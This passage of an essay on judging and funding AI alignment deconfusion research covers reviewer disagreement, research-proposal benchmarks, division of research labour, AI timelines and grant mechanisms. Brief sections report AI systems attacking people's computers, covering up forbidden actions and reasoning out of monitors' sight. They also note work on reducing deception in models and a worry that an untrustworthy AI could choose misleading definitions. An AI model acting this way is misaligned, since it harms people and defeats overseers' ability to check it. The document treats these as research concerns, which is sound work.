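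He thought neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was very compelling on its own. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" gives a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in pi. The obvious methods for the two tasks seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Reviewers who graded the papers one at a time were therefore likely to miss why MIRI valued them. Logical induction was the fifth result under review, but MIRI hadn't written it up, and only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it.

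Soares also applied a different standard. The algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" takes double-exponential time, something like 2^(2ⁿ) steps to reach stage n. That is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. One reviewer wanted to help people make decisions with limited time, and counted this as a serious fault. Soares agreed about the running time but had a different purpose in mind for the method. He was starting from ideal theories that no computer can run, so he counted any computable method as progress.

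This doesn't explain the whole dispute. Soares guessed that he and the advisers mainly disagreed about how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI comes first. These disagreements are about the world, so more reviews of the same papers wouldn't resolve them.

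Before the reviews, Soares gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of a good reception from outsiders, and "Asymptotic Convergence" 8%. MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the most useful ideas have simple cores, so a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem will think "Oh I could have thought of that". If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about whether it had made progress.

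That is plausible for deconfusion, but reviewers would react the same way to an idea that really is trivial. A judge can tell the difference by asking reviewers to write down their own answers to the paper's question before they read it.

MIRI learned more from the reviews about its proofs. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. One reviewer found several problems in the proof and wrote that its validity couldn't be established, but suspected it could be repaired. Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, then published clarifications.

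### Reviewers disagree in other fields too

Reviewers disagree about ordinary science too, not only about unusual fields like agent foundations. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers can recognise a bad application.

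In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 26% of them. That may sound low, but each committee accepted only about 22.5% of papers. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed about

2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 35%.

In a 2014 experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and more than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. When the experiment was repeated in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23% of them. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with citations. They concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

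### What experts and AI models make of safety proposals

The best recent evidence from AI safety is *TASTE*, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). They used an AI model to write 135 research proposals and had ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The time allotted was about ten minutes per proposal.

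Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion didn't help overall, since agreement afterwards was 49%. But among judgments that a researcher reported with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Each of these last two figures comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so part of the rise could be luck.

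To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Because the benchmark leaves out close calls, a funder can't use either figure to decide how far to trust an expert's opinion of a typical proposal.

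The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the human labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Fable 5's score was only narrowly better than chance, and the other models' scores were close enough to 50% to be explained by chance. Some models went against their instructions by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the causes of disagreement:

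| Cause | Share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text, doubt about whether the proposal answers the prompt, or ignorance of earlier work | 37% | Read again, rewrite or look it up |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Run an experiment, or wait |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | None, unless someone changes their priorities |
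| Other | 19% | Unclear |

So more than a third of the disagreement was avoidable, and only about a fifth clearly came from different priorities. Different priorities would probably account for a larger share in research on agency, where people's plans differ more than these ten researchers' plans did.

TASTE says little directly about conceptual research. All its proposals are for empirical work, and the human proposals used to generate them covered topics such as oversight and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. None appears to be about finding a better definition of a concept.

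A dataset called LMCA is closer to deconfusion. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how well AI models handle questions that lack practical feedback from experiments. Epoch AI describes the dataset as 560 positions on subjects such as decision theory and AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them. The idea is that experts can judge an argument even if they disagree about the conclusion. But the experts supplied only 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the arguments have just one rating, which can't show whether a second expert would agree.

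AI judges may be most useful for screening. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training mainly improved a model's ability to recognise low-quality critiques, many of them written by AI. The human reviewers at NeurIPS had a similar strength.

### What AI changes

A computer can now do part of the reviewers' job. The reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found an error involving a bound on the chance that a random total reaches a number M. The bound holds for any fixed M, but the proof used it for a random M. M could then be the total itself, and the bound would give a chance below 1 to something sure to happen. A proof checker would have rejected this step, because it is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. AI models can write proofs in the form these checkers need, which leaves experts free to assess other things.

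Reviewers should also give less weight to difficulty. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked how long a graduate student would take to reach comparable results. If an AI model can prove a theorem in an afternoon, the time a student would need is weak evidence of whether the theorem was worth proving.

A checked proof can't show that a definition captures agency, since even the definition that counts a rock as an agent supports correct theorems. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought its theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to think it had defined the right properties. That objection would remain even if a computer had verified every line. Reviewers of a checked result should therefore check that the definitions and the formal statement of the theorem match what the paper says in words.

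AI has made faster progress on problems where a measurement can replace the judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. They scored each method on several benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

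For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 achieves 75% of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

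AI agents could also produce 150 definitions of agency, each with verified theorems, but no benchmark would show which is best. Someone could build one from examples of agents and non-agents, but would first have to decide which disputed cases count as agents. AI may therefore make good judges of definitions more valuable, because there will be many more definitions to judge.

### A procedure for a review panel

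The LMCA ratings are a useful template for a panel because they score an argument's qualities separately. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) lists these as overall quality, centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, whether the argument contains dead weight, and whether it sticks to a single issue. When the paper compares a model's ratings with a human's, it counts only overall quality and clarity for arguments that the human found unclear. This makes sense, because it is hard to judge whether an argument is correct without understanding it.

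For a result about agency, three ratings are probably enough: correctness, clarity and usefulness. A panel could work as follows:

1. The author submits related papers together and states the confusion they are meant to resolve. Reviewers write down how they would resolve it before they see the author's answer.
2. Two readers who don't know the work restate its main claim. If they can't, the paper goes back to the author before anyone rates its correctness.
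3. A proof checker or a specialist verifies the theorems. Someone else assesses whether the definitions fit the cases they are supposed to cover.
4. At least three reviewers with different plans for making AI safe rate the paper's usefulness. One should expect to need a theory of agency and one should doubt it. Each names their plan and says what they would do with the result.
5. Reviewers score alone and report their confidence, then discuss and score again. The panel keeps both sets of scores, in case people merely deferred to a colleague.
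6. The panel reports every score and sorts the remaining disagreements into matters of fact, forecasts and priorities.

Suppose three reviewers each rate one paper's usefulness at 5 out of 10, and rate another's at 9, 5 and 1. Both papers average 5, but the first is moderately useful on every plan, while the second may be essential to one plan and nearly worthless to another. A funder might treat them very differently, so the panel should report who gave the 9 and the 1, and what each of them expects to happen. If the reviewer who gave the 1 misread the theorem, the panel should correct the mistake and ask for a new score. If that reviewer expects AI to be built without any theory of agency, the panel should keep the score.

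## Decide what to pursue or fund while the disagreement lasts

After a panel reports a 9 and a 1 for the same paper, a funder still has to decide whether to pay for the author's next paper. The funder doesn't first have to settle who is right about AI, because people can have good reasons to work on an idea they don't believe.

### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. One of his examples is John Dalton's atomic theory. In the early nineteenth century, chemists usually explained reactions by the attractions between substances, and this approach had solved far more problems than Dalton's. But Dalton could explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, so chemists had a reason to pursue his theory before they had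 much reason to accept it.

An idea is *pursuit-worthy* if it deserves further work now, whether or not it is true. Laudan judged this by how fast an approach was solving problems, which is little help in a field that has barely started. In *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit* (2014), Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer instead assess an idea's potential, including whether it could explain something significant and whether it has a "programmatic character", meaning that researchers have some way to tackle its open problems. Šešelja and Erik Weber applied this account to continental drift. They concluded that early twentieth-century geologists would have been irrational to reject the theory as unworthy of pursuit, even though nobody could yet convincingly explain what moved the continents.

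Will Fleisher adds, in *Pursuit and inquisitive reasons* (2022), that some good reasons to work on a theory aren't evidence for it. For instance, the theory may be easy to test or suggest new experiments.

The two-year project is about when a system that succeeds at many goals can also adapt if its actions start to have different effects. A sceptic may expect that if companies build safe AI at all, they will do it without any theory of agency. She can still grant that the question is clear, that the team knows what to try first, and that either answer would correct some published arguments, while thinking there is only a 5% chance that the answer will ever make an AI system safer.

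That makes the project worth pursuing, but many other projects are too, and she can't fund them all. Her choice should depend partly on how many people are already working on each approach.

### Dividing researchers between two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between rival approaches. If every scientist picks the approach that looks most likely to succeed, nobody explores the others. The community may do better if some members work on an approach that everyone considers less likely to succeed.

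Suppose ten researchers want to find a reliable way to align AI. They can run experiments on trained models or work on the theory of agency. They think there is a 50% chance that experiments can solve the problem at all, and a 20% chance that theory can. If an approach can work, each person working on it has an independent 30% chance of finding the solution. With n people, the approach succeeds with probability

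(chance that it can work) × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

The first person on an approach adds the most, because later ones increasingly duplicate a success that somebody else would have had. If the two approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − chance for experiments) × (1 − chance for theory).

| Experimenters | Theorists | Experiments succeed | Theory succeeds | At least one succeeds |
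|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48.6% | 0% | 48.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 48.0% | 6.0% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 47.1% | 10.2% | 52.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 45.9% | 13.1% | 53.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 44.1% | 15.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 41.6% | 16.6% | 51.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

The best split is seven experimenters and three theorists, even though everyone agrees that experiments are much more promising. Having one theorist more or fewer makes the result only about half a percentage point worse. Whether theory deserves priority over other research therefore depends on how many theorists there already are, and someone who would hire a third could reasonably refuse to hire a fourth.

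Now suppose three judges disagree about the probabilities:

| Judge | Experiments can work | Theory can work | Best split | Success with no theorists | Success with three theorists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 7 and 3 | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Sceptic | 50% | 2% | 10 and 0 | 48.6% | 46.6% |
| Theorist | 10% | 50% | 2 and 8 | 9.7% | 39.0% |

The sceptic wants no theorists, but thinks that moving three people to theory would lose only 2 percentage points, while the theorist thinks it would gain 29. A funder who trusts the three judges equally and averages their estimates for each split should choose six experimenters and four theorists. Averaging gives a lot of influence to anyone who makes a bold estimate, so the funder has to decide how far to trust each judge before seeing their estimates.

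Kitcher also showed that scientists who want credit for themselves may spread out without being told to. In the moderate judge's example, ten experimenters would have a 48.6% chance of success between them, or about 4.9% each. A lone theorist would have a 6% chance of getting all the credit for theory, so somebody should switch. A second theorist would have to share, leaving each with 5.1%, which is slightly worse than the 5.3% that each of the nine remaining experimenters has. Ambition therefore produces one theorist when the best number is three, and a funder who wants more has to pay for them. (This ignores cases where both approaches succeed.)

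Michael Strevens developed the model in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule works well when a second discovery of the same thing adds little, because it draws more people to the approach more likely to succeed than a rule that rewards everyone who succeeds would. That condition often fails in conceptual work. Church published a definition of computability before Turing did, but Turing's was the one that convinced Gödel. A funder of research on agency should therefore be willing to pay for a second definition of a concept that already has one.

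The example assumes that either approach could succeed alone, which people who make the deconfusion case usually deny. If success needs both theory and experiments, the chance of success is the product of the two chances. A judge's probabilities then scale the chance of success by the same factor for every split, so they don't affect which split is best. In this example, the best split is always five and five, provided no judge puts either probability at zero. Judges who agree that both kinds of work are necessary can therefore agree about how to divide people, even if they disagree widely about the odds.

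In practice, approaches rarely succeed or fail independently. If experiments and theory are both likely to fail because companies ignore the results, adding theorists does little to guard against experiments failing. Researchers also aren't interchangeable, since someone good at proofs may be a mediocre experimenter.

### What a deadline does to slow research

So far, we have counted success no matter when it comes. But most people who want a theory of agency for safety think they need it before *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

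Forecasts of when that will happen vary widely. One forecast in *broad timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives roughly a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. A simple curve that comes close to these figures is

P(still in time after d years) = 2^(−d/m),

where m is the number of years within which the forecaster puts the chance at 50%. The table compares m = 5 with a much longer forecast, m = 20.

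| Delay before the research is useful | Still in time, short forecast | Still in time, long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 81% | 95% |
| 5 years | 50% | 84% |
| 10 years | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 6% | 50% |

Studies that traced innovations back to their origins suggest that 20 years is not a pessimistic delay for undirected research. To be as good a choice as an 18-month project, a project with that delay would have to be 13 times as valuable under the short forecast, but only 1.9 times as valuable under the long one. If the two forecasts get equal weight, averaging the chances they give puts the figure at about 3.

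Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how probable each scenario is and how much difference a strategy would make in it, which it calls leverage. The forecaster in *broad timelines* thinks leverage is higher if AI arrives soon, partly because those scenarios are riskier and people can plan for a world that has changed less. If work that arrives in time does three times as much good in the short scenario, the advantage the slow project needs rises from about 3 to about 5. Forethought doubts that short scenarios deserve this extra weight.

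The calculation makes slow research look bad only to people who are fairly confident that AI will arrive soon. It also assumes that the delay is fixed and that humans do all the work.

### Leaving unfinished theory for AI to complete

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, rejects that last assumption. He expects AI systems to take over alignment research eventually, perhaps shortly before AI becomes transformative. How well people can direct those systems will depend on how well they already understand the possible lines of research. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can help them specify what the AI should develop, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. He therefore thinks it makes sense to prioritize work that humans couldn't make practical for decades, such as agent foundations and decision theory. His argument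 doesn't assume that transformative AI will probably arrive late.

We can add this possibility to the calculation. Let h be the chance that, if AI arrives first, it finishes the work in time *and* would not have done so without the human start:

P(useful) = P(humans finish in time) + P(AI arrives first) × h.

For the 20-year project on the short forecast, h = 0.1 raises the chance from 6% to 16%, since 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.1 = 0.156. The 18-month project gains much less, from 81% to 83%, because AI seldom arrives before that project is finished. So the slow project now has to be about 5 times as valuable as the fast one, instead of 13 times. Even a small chance of a successful handover makes a big difference, but most objections to Nesov's argument are reasons to think h is below 0.1.

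Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to tell the AI systems to do the work. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, they probably won't have their AI systems pursue it. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on building credibility and a widely agreed account of how their work will help. This is a problem for deconfusion research, which has never had such an account.

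John Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because outside researchers can already use models close to the best ones and will keep that access as long as one leading company sells it. Lucas Teixeira countered that companies would reserve most of their computing power for their own research, leaving outsiders uncompetitive. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models if those models became too dangerous or too profitable to share. If progress sped up enough, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with far weaker models. So theorists who want AI to continue their work may need an arrangement with a company before outsiders fall behind.

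Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Such research also takes time away from monitoring current models and from policy work. A flawed theory might entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe an argument that they should carry on as before, which is a good reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

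Another commenter, Haiku, objected that the AI assistant would be untrustworthy. This objection is serious because people may need the theory to tell whether they can trust the AI completing it. Proof checkers help verify the theorems, but a dishonest or careless AI could still choose a definition that leaves out what matters. Even the best AI model in the *TASTE* study was only narrowly better than chance at judging research proposals.

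That problem also suggests that theorists who accept Nesov's argument should list what a definition of agency must achieve, provide clear cases for testing it, record failed definitions and why they failed, and note which disputed cases matter for safety. These would help an AI that can prove theorems quickly more than another ten partial results, which it would have little need for. Humans can check them, and they make it harder for anyone, human or AI, to substitute an easier problem.

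### Teams that chose faster work

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now favours work that is likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

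Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on what they write to catch problems. The team found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know the models' reasoning at the time.

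A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind. The team there also moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks, chose problems that suited its particular skills, and began to measure its progress by experiment.

These decisions are consistent with Nesov's earlier point that interpretability more plausibly has short-term uses than agent foundations does. A team that can read some of a model's internal activity can apply the same skills to urgent work, an option few theorists of agency have. The decisions do show that people with a long-term agenda can change it when the delay starts to matter. If two large teams switch to fast research, even for good reasons, the case for someone else to stay with slow research gets slightly stronger, because the next person to work on a slow problem adds more after others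 have left it.

### How funders choose

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million, offers grants of up to £1 million for research on a published list of problems that draws on fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Publishing a list is a good way to recruit experts who have no opinion about how to align AI, because they can see what the question is and whether they could answer it. It suits people who want to extend a known theorem better than people who are still looking for the question. Of Dovetail's sample projects, the multi-step version of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem would be easy to describe in such an application, while "formalizing the fragility of value" would be hard.

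Lightcone Commons, a platform that distributes money from several donors, lets evaluators disagree openly. It belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong. Each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them and specifies how much to give each before moving to the next. Donors can make the same kind of list for projects or for evaluators. When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that those grants are decided.

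Suppose one evaluator controls $3 million and would give a theorist up to $100,000, while another controls $1 million and would give up to $180,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first evaluator pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $80,000 alone. An evaluator who thinks the work is worthless pays nothing but can't block it.

This suits conceptual research, where one judge may give a 9 and another a 1, because a project needs only one well-funded supporter. But it favours projects that somebody has overestimated. If seven evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of badly overrating a useless project, there is a 52% chance that at least one of them will. The lack of a veto is a more serious problem for people who think a theory of agents would speed up dangerous AI, since they can only argue with the other evaluators and donors.

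Evaluators also have little time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls a 2026 round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an older fund that uses a similar method. Its evaluators had more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or less than nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt short of time. *SFF is very suboptimal* criticizes the same fund for dividing the work badly and lacking institutional knowledge. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise, which should help, but it may also mean that only people who already like decision theory read a paper on the subject.

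Both systems also let donors back a person's judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that the donor hears what the evaluators think of each project and also decides how much to value deferring to each evaluator. Lightcone Commons goes further with "direct grantors", who receive a budget and can make grants immediately without anyone else's agreement. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of the project's funding from that round goes back into the grantor's budget.

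That is probably the best arrangement for very early deconfusion work. A grantor who has talked with a researcher for several hours may see that her work is promising, even if she can't yet explain it in an application. But the grantor may also be her friend or share her assumptions, and a donor can't easily distinguish good judgment from agreement from the outside. A donor could ask grantors to record what they expect each project to clarify, then have someone else check two years later whether it did.

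Theorists also cannot assume that evaluators with a sympathetic background will support their work. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are both evaluators for Lightcone Commons, doubted that MIRI's agent foundations work would produce significant results soon enough.

None of these mechanisms protects slow research from a sudden loss of funding. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the money for AI safety, including the fortunes of donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, depends on the price of AI companies. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything.

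Another commenter wondered whether this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had slowed down. For slow theoretical research, funding seems more likely to be worth more in that world. A slowdown would give a 20-year project time to be useful, but its donors would run out of money at the same time. Donors who value this research mainly because AI might arrive late should consider paying for several years of it in advance.
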